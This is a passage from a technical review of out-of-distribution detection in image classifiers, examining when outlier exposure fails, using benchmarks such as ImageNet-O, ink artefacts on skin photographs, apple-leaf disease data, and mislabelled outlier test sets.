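Here $p^{(m)}(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from classifier $m$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely. Suppose one of two classifiers gives "dog" a probability of 1 for a picture and the other gives "truck" a probability of 1. Their average gives each class 0.5, so the first term is $\log 2$, about 0.69, the second is zero, and $I(x)$ is 0.69. If both classifiers instead give each class 0.5, the two terms cancel and $I(x)$ is zero, because $I(x)$ measures disagreement between the classifiers and excludes uncertainty they share.

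Disagreement is only an indirect sign that a picture belongs to none of the classes, since the ensemble's members could also disagree about a badly distorted picture of a dog. But the method is useful for comparing detectors because the generated pictures do not depend on which detector is being tested. Mukhoti and colleagues found that ensembles and vision transformers, which do well on standard tests, did consistently worse on the generated pictures. This held for handwritten digits, both CIFAR sets and ImageNet, so the problem is not limited to small pictures.

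They also found that models which did better on the generated pictures tended to do better on standard tests. In the scores that Yoon and colleagues report, the rank correlation between AUCs on real and generated house numbers is about 0.81 for the eleven detectors with an AUC above 90% on the real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests put the detectors in the same order. For faces the correlation is about 0.88. The search therefore lowers the scores a great deal but changes the order of the detectors much less.

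Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, search for something more specific: a generated face that the classifier puts in a chosen class, such as "airplane". They generate the faces with a StyleGAN trained on photographs of faces or on cartoon faces. With access to the classifier's internals, they follow the slope of the loss. Without that access, they use Powell's method, which searches along one direction at a time and needs only the classifier's outputs. The average success rate was over 97% with access and at least 62% without it.

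Those rates are for classifiers with no detector, and the search stops as soon as the chosen class has the highest probability. With ten classes, that probability can be just above 10%, so a successful attack may not produce a confident prediction. Hu and Pang also attacked classifiers protected by OE and ATOM, for which they considered other loss functions, and report that the generated pictures evaded both. This extends the finding on generated faces to a different search and generator. The attack searches for a new face for each victim model, so it does not test transfer.

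## The same failure in detectors trained without outliers

Classifiers trained without outliers also accept many outliers, so outlier training does not create the failure. In the 2022 comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the plain CIFAR-10 classifier accepted only slightly more CIFAR-100 images than OE did. Outlier-exposure detectors use the same architectures as ordinary classifiers, so a weakness common to ordinary classifiers could easily remain after the extra training. Three larger studies, mostly of detectors trained without outliers, show how widely detectors share such weaknesses.

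### ImageNet-O: photographs that fooled one classifier

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 outlier pictures for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000 classes of ImageNet. To build it, Hendrycks and colleagues deleted the ImageNet-1K pictures from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection. They then ran a ResNet-50 classifier on the rest and kept the pictures that it assigned to a class with high probability. From these, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear photographs by hand.

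Both collections came from the same procedure, so the outliers should differ from the in-distribution photographs mainly in what they show. The differences can be small. For example, ImageNet-1K has a triceratops class, and ImageNet-O contains pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

Hendrycks and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) instead of the AUC. They sort all the images from least to most confident, find the share of outliers among the images up to and including each outlier, and average these shares. There are 2,000 outliers and 10,000 in-distribution images (50 from each of 200 of the 1,000 classes), so a random order gives 2,000/12,000, or 16.7%. A perfect order gives 100%, and the worst order, with every outlier after all the in-distribution images, gives about 9%.

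| Classifier | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 16.2% |
| VGG-19 | 16.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 20.5% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

None of these networks was used to choose the pictures, yet the first four do about as well as chance. Larger and newer designs do only slightly better. DeiT-base is a vision transformer, which has no convolutions and so works quite differently from a ResNet. On average, about a quarter of the images it would flag are outliers, compared with a sixth for random flagging.

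Changing the score made almost no difference. Using the largest logit instead of the top probability changed DenseNet-121's result from 16.1% to 15.8% and ResNeXt-101's from 20.5% to 20.6%. Training a ResNet-50 to predict an image's rotation, which had helped with difficult outliers elsewhere, left it at 16.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that the networks rely on the same superficial cues. They looked through tens of thousands of candidates for ImageNet-A, a companion set of photographs of known classes that classifiers mislabel. Networks seemed to depend too heavily on colour, texture and background, associating snow with shovels, for example. Reliance on some of these cues may also explain the results on ImageNet-O, but the researchers described it only for ImageNet-A.

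The experiment shows transfer only for the set as a whole, since two networks could each have an AUPR of 16% but give their highest scores to different pictures. It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from selecting the pictures with a ResNet-50. Pictures from neighbouring classes might be hard for these networks even without that selection, so a random sample of ImageNet-22K would be a useful control.

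### Why ImageNet-O does not settle the question for OE

Hendrycks and colleagues did not test OE on ImageNet-O. Hendrycks and the other developers of OE had made it work on the 64-by-64-pixel images of Tiny ImageNet, but not on ImageNet-1K at 224 by 224. Other researchers have since used OE to train detectors on parts of ImageNet, and these detectors still accepted many outliers in some of the tests described earlier.

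Testing an outlier-trained detector on ImageNet-O also requires choosing the training outliers carefully. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend training only on the 1,000 known classes, because the set becomes trivial for models that train on ImageNet-22K, the source of every picture in ImageNet-O. ImageNet-22K would otherwise be an obvious choice of training outliers, since the 2018 OE experiments used it for Tiny ImageNet and Places365. But a detector trained to reject all of it would already have seen the test pictures in training, so a good result would show little about how it handles unfamiliar outliers.

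One result seems to contradict the warning. A ResNet-50 trained first on ImageNet-21K, which is largely the same collection, and then on the 1,000 classes reached an AUPR of only 21.9%, lower than DeiT-base reached without the extra pictures. The task was therefore far from trivial for this network. However, it learned the extra pictures as members of their own classes, and its training never penalised confidence on them. Including an outlier in training is evidently not enough to give it a low score. The warning is much more plausible when training labels the same pictures as outliers.

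### Choosing hard classes for each model

ImageNet-O also depends on the choice of ResNet-50. In *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) tested 484 public ImageNet classifiers on it and concluded that the set is strongly biased, because many did quite well while ResNet-50 did very badly. Their later paper, *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), updates part of this work and reports that all the other models beat ResNet-50.

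That ranking does not match the AUPRs above, where ResNet-18 does slightly worse than a newly trained ResNet-50. Perhaps the larger study used the ResNet-50 that had selected the pictures, or a close copy. The two studies also used different measures. Either way, the pictures fool other networks less than they fool the one that selected them.

Galil and colleagues avoid this bias by finding hard outliers for each model separately. They took ImageNet-21K and removed the known classes, along with broader and narrower versions of them. "Bear" had to go, for example, because "brown bear" is a known class. This left 12,563 classes with 200 pictures each. For each model, the difficulty of a class $y$ is the average top probability on 150 of its pictures, the set $E_y$:

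$$s(y)=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{x\in E_y}\max_k p_k(x)$$

They sorted the classes by difficulty, formed every group of 1,000 neighbouring classes in that order, and kept eleven groups, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10). They then tested the model on the other 50 pictures of each class, because a class can look hard by chance on the first 150, and testing on those would make the model seem worse than it is.

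Detection got worse at each level, and at level 10 every model was close to chance. By the bound in the previous section, an AUC of 50% means a model accepts at least 47% of the outliers at the usual threshold. Even the best classifiers can barely distinguish about a thousand classes of ordinary photographs from the known classes. Each model was tested on its own thousand classes, though, so these results show only that the models' averages are similar.

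Success on easy outliers is a poor guide to success on harder ones. In the 2023 paper, which covers 525 models, the rank correlation between results at levels 0 and 10 was 0.38, compared with 0.99 between levels 5 and 6.

### Do the models have the same hard classes?

Galil and colleagues report that the classes chosen at each difficulty level, pooled over all 484 models, include every class in the collection. A class that is hard for one model can therefore be easy for another. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because 1,000 classes are chosen for each model, making 484,000 choices in total. Two unusual models are enough to put the same class in both the hardest and easiest groups.

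The statement can't be exactly right either, because the same paper reports that some classes are in the hardest group for every model, so they can't be in the easiest group for any. In the 2023 paper's more careful version, most classes appear at every level for at least one model, but some reach level 10 for most or even all models.

Those exceptions are strong evidence that the models share a weakness. Each model's hardest group contains about 8% of the classes, so if the models' weaknesses were unrelated, a given class would have practically no chance of being in all 484 groups. One obvious common cause is that the models all learned the same 1,000 classes. The overlap between pairs of models would show how typical the exceptions are. Two unrelated models would share about 80 of their hardest thousand classes, so an average well above 80 would mean that the models have much more in common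 than a few extreme cases.

The viceroy butterfly is one of the classes that are hard for nearly every model. It closely resembles the monarch, a known class, and all 525 models in the 2023 study labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs. People who don't know butterflies would make the same mistake, but an expert can tell the two apart by a black line across the viceroy's hindwing.

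In a second case from the 2022 study, 105 of the 484 models labelled the same viceroy picture a fox squirrel, which resemblance to the monarch does not explain. With 1,000 possible labels, that many models are unlikely to agree by chance, so they probably react to the same detail of the picture. This is direct evidence that many models give the same input the same wrong label, but it does not show that they accept the input as in-distribution. A model could choose "fox squirrel" with a low probability and still reject the picture.

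CLIP, which is trained to match images with text, may find the same classes hard for a different reason. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with the name of each class. Its best version beat 96% of the other models on average over the eleven levels but fell below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suggest that similar names are part of the problem. "Viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" share a word, so CLIP may confuse even butterflies that look quite different.

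How hard a class is to detect depends on the score as well as the network. ODIN, a method that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before scoring it, improved some models and harmed others, and its effect on a single model could vary with the level. Galil and colleagues chose new hard classes for each score they tested, because using classes chosen to be hard for the top-probability score could have given the other scores an unfair advantage.

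The 2022 study also included models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where they had already seen the outlier classes under their own labels. This pretraining improved detection somewhat up to level 6 but worsened it at higher levels. As with the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, earlier exposure to the outliers did not reliably lower confidence on them.

### Ink marks that are easier to detect when they match

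In the butterfly example, the outliers are hard to detect because they resemble a known class. By contrast, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 40 detection methods tested were worse at detecting artefacts, such as ink marks on photographs of skin, when the artefacts looked unlike the region that the classifier relies on. The tests covered 3,795 combinations of settings on seven benchmarks of medical and industrial images. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people who were counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

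In the main example, a classifier labels skin lesions as malignant or benign. The lesions are reddish, and the training photographs contain no ink. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data, had a 31.5% higher AUC for detecting red ink than black ink. Its AUC was 77.0% for red ink and 63.6% for green, purple and black ink together.

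Only 22 of the photographs had red ink alone, while 839 had black. Anthony and colleagues averaged the results over 25 trained networks but used the same 22 photographs for all of them. Their significance test therefore shows that the difference would probably recur with a new network, but not that it would recur with new photographs.

Two controlled experiments make the general effect more convincing. In the first, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts that appear in some skin photographs. Most methods detected lesion-coloured charts more easily than black ones, although the charts' shape and texture were unchanged. In the second, they added small squares to chest X-rays and trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart. With normal X-rays, where the heart is bright, the AUC of the Mahalanobis score fell by 6.3% as the squares went from bright to dark. When they darkened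 the hearts in the training images, the pattern reversed, and the AUC fell by 4.3% as the squares went from dark to bright. The background was otherwise the same, so the appearance of the heart probably caused the change.

The next table gives the average loss of AUC on the real skin photographs when the ink or chart did not resemble a lesion.

| Kind of method | Number of methods | Mean loss of AUC, in points |
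|---|---|---|
| Uses features from inside the classifier | 17 | 7.1 |
| Uses the classifier's output or last features | 13 | 1.5 |
| Changes how the classifier trains | 5 | 6.5 |
| Uses a separate model | 5 | 6.8 |

On average across the two kinds of artefact, 37 of the 40 methods lost AUC, but many of the losses were small. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Anthony and colleagues used the test results to choose the best settings for each artefact. With features from some layers of the network, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no better than black ink.

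The industrial results are weaker evidence. The metal-nut test has eight pictures with blue ink and eight with black, and both colours are about equally far from the nuts' average colour. The paper labels blue as the similar colour in one place and black in another.

All the methods scored the same photographs, but the results are AUCs for each group of colours. They show that many detectors are weak on the same kind of input, but not whether they accept the same photographs.

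What counts as an outlier also differs here. A photograph of a benign lesion with ink beside it still shows a benign lesion, so by the definition used so far it is in-distribution, though it looks unusual. Anthony and colleagues argue that a detector should reject it anyway, because the classifier becomes unreliable. Its accuracy was about 20 points lower on photographs with purple ink and 9 points lower with black. The ink on nuts and pills fits the earlier, stricter definition better, since those classifiers sort objects by type of defect and ink was not one of the types.

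### The proposed cause

Anthony and colleagues trace the effect to the way many methods treat variation inside the network. The features of the training images vary a lot in some directions and little in others. In simplified form, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$d^2=\sum_k\frac{a_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $a_k$ is how far an image lies from the average in direction $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the training images in that direction. A shift of 4 adds 16 to the sum if the variance is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 16. If a change of colour moves an image mostly in high-variance directions, even a very strange colour adds little to the distance.

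To test this, they measured how well each direction separated artefacts of similar and dissimilar colours. For the ink photographs, the rank correlation between this separation and the variance was 0.47, so colour tends to affect the high-variance directions, but only moderately. They then used the charts to find the five directions most sensitive to colour, removed those directions, and tested on the ink photographs. The gap between colours shrank for several methods, but not all. This supports the explanation, because removing the supposed cause reduced the effect on a different artefact.

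The explanation is mainly about methods that use internal features. OE scores an image by its top class probability, and the methods that rely on the classifier's output showed a much smaller effect.

### The two methods with training outliers

Two of the 40 methods used training outliers: OE and a reject class (another name for the background class). Both are among the five methods that change how the classifier trains. All five lost AUC when the colours did not match, by 1.5 to 14.7 points on average, so outlier training did not remove the effect. The loss appears to be about 3 points for OE and 11 for the reject class, compared with 1.6 for a plain classifier scored by its top probability.

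Outlier training helped with the charts. The plain classifier had an AUC of 57.5% on charts that resembled the lesion and 55.4% on the others, and both outlier-trained detectors scored at least six points higher in each case. On green, purple and black ink, the colours that looked least like a lesion, neither outlier-trained detector did better than the plain classifier's 68.7%.

The training outliers were small CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, which look nothing like ink marks on skin. The result is a fair test of whether a detector trained to reject unrelated photographs also rejects ink, but training outliers closer to the artefacts might have worked better.

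## Tests in which the training outliers no longer resemble the test outliers

When outlier training does not help, as with most colours of ink on the skin photographs, there are two common explanations. One is that no training outlier resembled the test outliers, so training never lowered the scores of such inputs. The other is that the test outliers have almost the same features (the internal numbers from which the network computes the logits) as in-distribution inputs, so no score based on those features can separate the two.

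Researchers can test whether poor coverage of the test outliers causes a failure by changing the training outliers and keeping everything else fixed. They can test the features by training a new classifier on them and checking whether it can tell in-distribution inputs from outliers. Poor coverage explains some failures of outlier exposure (OE) well, but OE also fails in cases where other detectors succeed with the same training outliers.

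### OE on small and large benchmarks

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that outlier exposure (OE) led on small images but fell behind on larger ones. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, OE had a mean AUC of 98.6% over six sets of outliers, against 94.4% for a plain classifier. The training outliers were 300,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images.

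The large-scale tests used ResNet-50 networks and two collections of training outliers: Places, which consists of scenes, and YFCC-15M, which has 15 million varied photographs. One test used the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and other ImageNet classes as outliers. The others divided collections of photographs of birds, cars and aircraft into known and unknown classes. Each test had an easier and a harder set of unknown classes. The table gives AUCs, with the highest logit as the confidence score.

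| Unknown classes | Plain classifier | OE with Places | OE with YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easier | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet, harder | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Birds, easier | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Birds, harder | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Cars, easier | 94.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Cars, harder | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft, easier | 90.7% | 88.4% | 74.2% |
| Aircraft, harder | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |
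| Mean | 84.1% | 81.0% | 74.2% |

(The means come from the columns. The paper prints 80.8% and 71.1% for the two OE detectors, which do not match its own figures.)

OE with YFCC-15M did worse than the plain classifier on every set. Its AUC on the harder aircraft was 66.6%, which means that it accepted at least 30% of them at the usual threshold. Scenes worked better as training outliers and gave a small gain on ImageNet. The YFCC-15M results would have been even worse with the top probability, OE's usual score. With that score, its AUC on the easier ImageNet classes was 68.4%, against 80.2% for the plain classifier.

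The larger collection therefore did more harm than the narrower one. One possible reason is that YFCC-15M contains pictures of the known classes, which OE would have trained the network to be unsure about. Wang and colleagues don't test this. OE is also hard to train at this size, as its developers had found with ImageNet, so some of the harm may not come from the choice of outliers.

The benchmark also includes damaged photographs and drawings of known ImageNet classes. OE had lower AUCs than the plain classifier on these too, but accepting a drawing of a known class is not an error under the definition used here.

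### Changing only the training outliers

The best evidence for the coverage explanation comes from a smaller experiment, in which Wang and colleagues replaced Tiny Images with YFCC-15M and kept CIFAR-10 as the main in-distribution set. They also trained classifiers on only some of a collection's classes and used other classes as outliers. The results are AUCs, again with the highest logit as the score.

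| Outliers | Plain classifier | OE with Tiny Images | OE with YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.5% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Textures | 91.5% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Places365 scenes | 91.6% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 96.9% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 96.1% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| iSUN scenes | 95.5% | 98.6% | 94.6% |
| Four held-out CIFAR-10 classes | 92.5% | 96.3% | 90.4% |
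| Ten CIFAR-100 classes | 95.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| Fifty CIFAR-100 classes | 91.8% | 98.7% | 89.3% |
| Held-out Tiny ImageNet classes | 81.3% | 80.2% | 81.4% |

OE did much better than the plain classifier on all three tests with CIFAR outliers when its training outliers came from Tiny Images, but worse on all three when they came from YFCC-15M. Both CIFAR sets were drawn from Tiny Images, which probably still contained many similar pictures after the researchers removed the CIFAR ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues' 2022 results for CIFAR-100 had suggested a similar pattern.

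Most of this does not show in the averages. Over the first six rows, changing the training outliers lowered OE's average AUC by only one point, because YFCC-15M was better for textures and Places365 and worse for the resized scenes. The choice of training outliers seems to affect which outliers a detector rejects much more than it affects the detector's average AUC.

Two other results in the same paper are harder to explain by coverage. When Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, OE no longer outperformed the plain classifier, with a mean AUC of 79.6% against 79.8%. OE still improved detection of house numbers, from 85.2% to 94.3%, but it worsened detection of resized LSUN scenes, from 81.6% to 73.2%. The test outliers were the same as before, and the training outliers presumably were too, so the overlap between them should not have changed.

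A broader version of the coverage explanation can accommodate this. The ideal OE score depends on how common an input is among the training outliers relative to the in-distribution data. CIFAR-100 has classes such as skyscrapers and roads, so a photograph of a street is closer to its images than to CIFAR-10's. The same training outliers could therefore include enough street scenes for the CIFAR-10 classifier but too few for the CIFAR-100 classifier.

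The training recipe affected OE's AUC for CIFAR-10 about ten times as much, on average, as the choice of training outliers did. With the same Tiny Images outliers, OE's mean AUC was 98.6% under Wang and colleagues' main settings and 88.0% under the original OE settings.

### Measuring the distance between outlier sets

To test the overlap explanation more directly, Wang and colleagues measured how far each set of test outliers lies from the training outliers in the feature space of a pre-trained network. For each test outlier, they found the $K$ training outliers with the most similar features and averaged the distances:

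$$\text{Dist}=\frac{1}{K\,|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d(f_i,f_{ik})$$

Here $D_{\text{test}}$ is the set of test outliers, $f_i$ is the feature vector of the $i$th one, scaled to length 1, and $f_{ik}$ is that of its $k$th nearest training outlier. With $K=2$, a test outlier whose nearest training outliers are at distances of 0.2 and 0.4 contributes 0.3 to the average. A second measure compares the training and test outliers as whole sets instead of matching individual pictures.

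OE's AUC fell as the distance between the training and test outliers grew, under both measures and on both the small and the large benchmarks. The overlap explanation predicts this, but the evidence is a correlation across a handful of datasets. Test sets far from the training outliers could also be hard for some other reason. For example, bird species are difficult for a bird classifier whatever it trains on, and they are also far from photographs of scenes.

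Wang and colleagues also looked up the nearest neighbours of individual test images among the in-distribution images and training outliers together. For textures and scenes shown to the CIFAR-10 detector, the neighbours were training outliers, but this was not consistently true on the large benchmarks. However, they used the features of the OE-trained network, and OE training may push all low-confidence inputs into the same region. A texture could therefore end up near the training outliers because the detector rejects it, even if the pictures look nothing alike.

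They also fine-tuned CLIP using OE, with YFCC-15M as the training outliers. They took each of more than twenty datasets in turn as the in-distribution data and the rest as test outliers, and found no clear relation between distance and detection. They suggest that CLIP is a special case because it had already learned from the YFCC-15M pictures, so treating them as outliers damaged its features. If so, the choice of training outliers matters not only for coverage but also because training on them can make the features worse.

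Benchmarks can also deliberately draw training and test outliers from different datasets. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) divides its outlier datasets into two groups and requires a detector tested on one group to be trained with outliers from the other.

### Does confidence measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes the more basic objection that a classifier's confidence measures how clearly an input fits one known class over the others, not whether it belongs to any of them. Confidence can therefore be low for an in-distribution input that is hard to label, and high for an outlier that has the features of one particular class.

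The paper has examples of both low confidence on in-distribution images and high confidence on outliers. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so classifiers are less confident about them. When only these photographs were used as in-distribution data, the AUC against pictures from unknown ImageNet classes was only about 60%. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks. Larger networks also make this kind of error. ImageNet classifiers could hardly distinguish pictures of striped textures from in-distribution photographs, and the top-probability score accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers across 14 models and three sets of outliers.

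On this argument, collecting more in-distribution data would not help even methods that try to measure uncertainty due to what the model has yet to learn. With unlimited data, a model would have nothing left to learn about the known classes, so this uncertainty would vanish for every input, even though outliers would still exist.

To see whether outlier exposure (OE) escapes the objection, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes over the data, with and without OE, and averaged three runs of each. The training outliers were small natural photographs from TIN-597. OE helped on most of the six outlier sets, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers, textures and scenes. The exception was MNIST, and the paper's explanation is essentially that the training outliers covered it poorly. The researchers did not test this by changing the training outliers, or examine whether the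 network's features could have separated the MNIST digits.

The accuracy loss of over 10% on known classes with a changed appearance came from tests on two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on CIFAR-10 photographs with fifteen kinds of damage. Lower confidence alone would not cause this loss, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so the training must have changed how the network ranks the classes. Accuracy also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no such loss when they introduced OE. The two experiments used different training outliers and training procedures, so the size of the loss probably depends on both.

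### The reply for outlier exposure

Defenders of outlier exposure (OE) can answer that the objection applies to a classifier trained without it. OE penalises confidence on a training outlier even when the outlier clearly resembles one of the classes, so low confidence can reflect either doubt between the classes or evidence that the input belongs to none of them. *AOE* likewise describes the uniform labels as a way to shape the classifier's behaviour outside the in-distribution data. The ideal OE score explicitly includes the probability that an input is in-distribution.

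This seems right but incomplete. The network that mistook dogs for trucks had no training outliers, and if it had been trained with pictures of dogs as outliers, OE would have penalised that error. But the score still mixes the two kinds of doubt, as in the example of the coins and poker chips, and it measures membership only relative to the training outliers. If an input is unlike any of them, nothing in the training prevents the network from being confident for the same reason the earlier network was.

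A detector with an explicit outlier class is a useful check because its score is meant to measure directly whether an input is an outlier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a small test of one, with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. The detector recognised bottles and cans as outliers but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. So even a detector trained to identify outliers directly can accept them when its training outliers cover too few kinds. This one had only two classes of training outliers, and a broader set might have improved it.

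### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* compares OE to training with an explicit outlier class on a more practical problem. The in-distribution data are 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, sorted into healthy leaves and four diseases. The training outliers are 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, and the test outliers are 8,041 images of cars, 5,640 of textures and 8,189 of flowers, none of them used in training. The network is a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify ImageNet.

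The table gives the share of outliers accepted, followed by the AUC. "Separate yes-or-no outputs" means the network estimates the probability of each disease independently, so all five probabilities can be low. The plain classifier and the one with separate outputs use no training outliers.

| Detector | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 100.0% (48.2%) | 94.2% (77.5%) | 100.0% (41.5%) |
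| Separate yes-or-no outputs | 90.4% (75.1%) | 66.0% (84.4%) | 74.5% (79.4%) |
| OE | 55.1% (87.3%) | 27.6% (93.3%) | 84.7% (82.6%) |
| Energy fine-tuning | 30.6% (93.8%) | 23.1% (94.2%) | 21.2% (95.2%) |
| Explicit outlier class | 0.0% (100.0%) | 0.0% (100.0%) | 0.1% (99.9%) |

OE accepted more than half of the cars and most of the flowers. It accepted more flowers than the classifier with separate outputs did, even though that classifier had no training outliers and OE's AUC on flowers was slightly higher. Outlier training barely changed balanced accuracy (the average over the five classes), which was 93.6% with OE and 93.4% without.

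On this test, the outlier-trained detectors did not share one set of failures. OE accepted about 6,900 of the flowers, while the detector with an explicit outlier class accepted roughly eight, so the two can have had at most about eight accepted flowers in common. Energy fine-tuning accepted about 1,700, so it must have rejected at least 5,000 of the flowers that OE accepted.

Poor coverage cannot explain these differences, because all three detectors had the same 1,600 training outliers. The network with the outlier class started from the ImageNet weights and was trained on leaves and outliers together. OE and energy fine-tuning both started from the finished leaf classifier, so the starting point can't explain the gap between those two. They differ in both the penalty and the score. Testing the energy score on the OE network would help separate these two causes, but the study does not include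 that test. With a heavy outlier penalty and a high learning rate, OE's predictions became nearly uniform even for leaves, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The task on which the outlier class is near-perfect is very different from the one with hamsters and mice, on which it failed. All the in-distribution pictures here are apple leaves, and none of the test outliers are. A detector that has learned to recognise apple leaves in general can reject every car and flower without having learned anything about either. Leaves with an unfamiliar disease would be a much harder test, but the study doesn't include any.

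### When the features are the problem

The plain leaf classifier's features separated flowers from leaves better than its softmax confidence score did. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, scoring each picture by how far its features were from those of the five most similar training leaves gave an AUC of 81%. The softmax score did far worse on the same flowers, with an AUC that the paper gives as 58% in its text and 41.5% in its main results. Energy fine-tuning raised the AUC of the feature distance to 98%, so it changed the features as well as the score.

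In other cases the features do seem inadequate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests this by training a linear classifier to separate ImageNet photographs from outliers, using the features of examples of both. An ordinary detector lacks this advantage because the test outliers aren't known in advance. The linear classifier still could not fully separate the harder sets. When the outliers were unknown ImageNet classes, its AUC fell more than 5% short of a perfect score, even for the largest network tested, a vision transformer pre-trained on a very large collection of images.

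The paper calls this error irreducible for any method that uses the features. That is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. The networks were also trained without OE, and OE can change the features. For OE, the result is better read as a sign of how much the training would have to change the features.

The same experiments show why that is difficult. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average, but the directions that were best for one set of outliers made detection of other sets worse. If outlier training works in a similar way, it could make a network rely more on the differences that help detect its training outliers and less on others. The training outliers would then help determine which features the network keeps, so coverage and features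 would be closely linked.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network might lose features that would make detection easy. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to choose between diseases. The paper proves that a classifier that keeps only the information it needs to predict its labels would discard that knowledge completely. Real networks discard less, but the paper's tests show the same tendency. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on a single kind of image accepted 38.9% of outliers that were other kinds of image. A method that used pre-trained features without fine-tuning accepted only 0.9%.

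The pre-trained features were much worse at detecting unknown classes of the same kind of image, with an acceptance rate of 79.7%, against 61.8% for the fine-tuned network. In a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), Yang, Kar and colleagues found that as a network is fine-tuned, its features become less varied and it tends to accept a larger share of outliers.

Neither paper's argument applies directly to outlier-exposure detectors. The proof assumes that all the training images are of one kind. Training on outliers breaks that assumption and helps preserve the features that distinguish leaves from everything else. The explicit outlier class might have done so well on the apple leaves because it had outliers from the start, while OE had to recover whatever features the leaf classifier had already lost. Running OE from the original ImageNet weights would test this, but the plant study's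 attempt to train on leaves and OE outliers together from the start did not converge stably.

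## Accepted "outliers" that belong to the in-distribution

An acceptance rate measures errors only if the test outliers really are outliers. If a supposed outlier shows a dog and the classifier has a dog class, the detector is right to accept it, but the test records an error. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked samples from twelve test sets by eye and found that in three of the sets, more than half of the pictures showed a known class. Correcting for this lowers many reported rates and casts doubt on some results, but the main failures of OE remain.

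### How many supposed outliers show a known class

All twelve sets are used to test classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked about 400 random pictures from each set for objects from the 1,000 known classes, including objects in the background. They left out unclear pictures, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

| Test set | Contents | Share showing a known class |
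|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | ImageNet-21K classes | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | ImageNet-21K classes | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' benchmark | ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | Classes from an older ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
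| Textures | Patterns such as stripes | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Pictures that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| Textures, four classes removed | Patterns such as stripes | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Plant species | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, chance could easily move the highest figures by five points either way.

Some of the overlap is between whole classes, such as hayfield in Places and hay in ImageNet-1K. In other pictures, the known object is there by accident, like a plane in a photograph of the sky, and comparing class names can't detect this. Other researchers had already removed four Textures classes that overlap with ImageNet-1K, such as "honeycombed", but a fifth of the remaining pictures still showed a known class.

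Classes can also overlap without their names showing it. The hierarchy behind ImageNet lists neither "police dog" nor "German shepherd" as a kind of the other, but most of the police dog pictures show German shepherds.

These mistakes penalise better classifiers more. One picture shows a flying fox in front of some oranges, and "orange" is a known class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the picture, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 classified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that it rejected the picture, and this decision was counted as correct.

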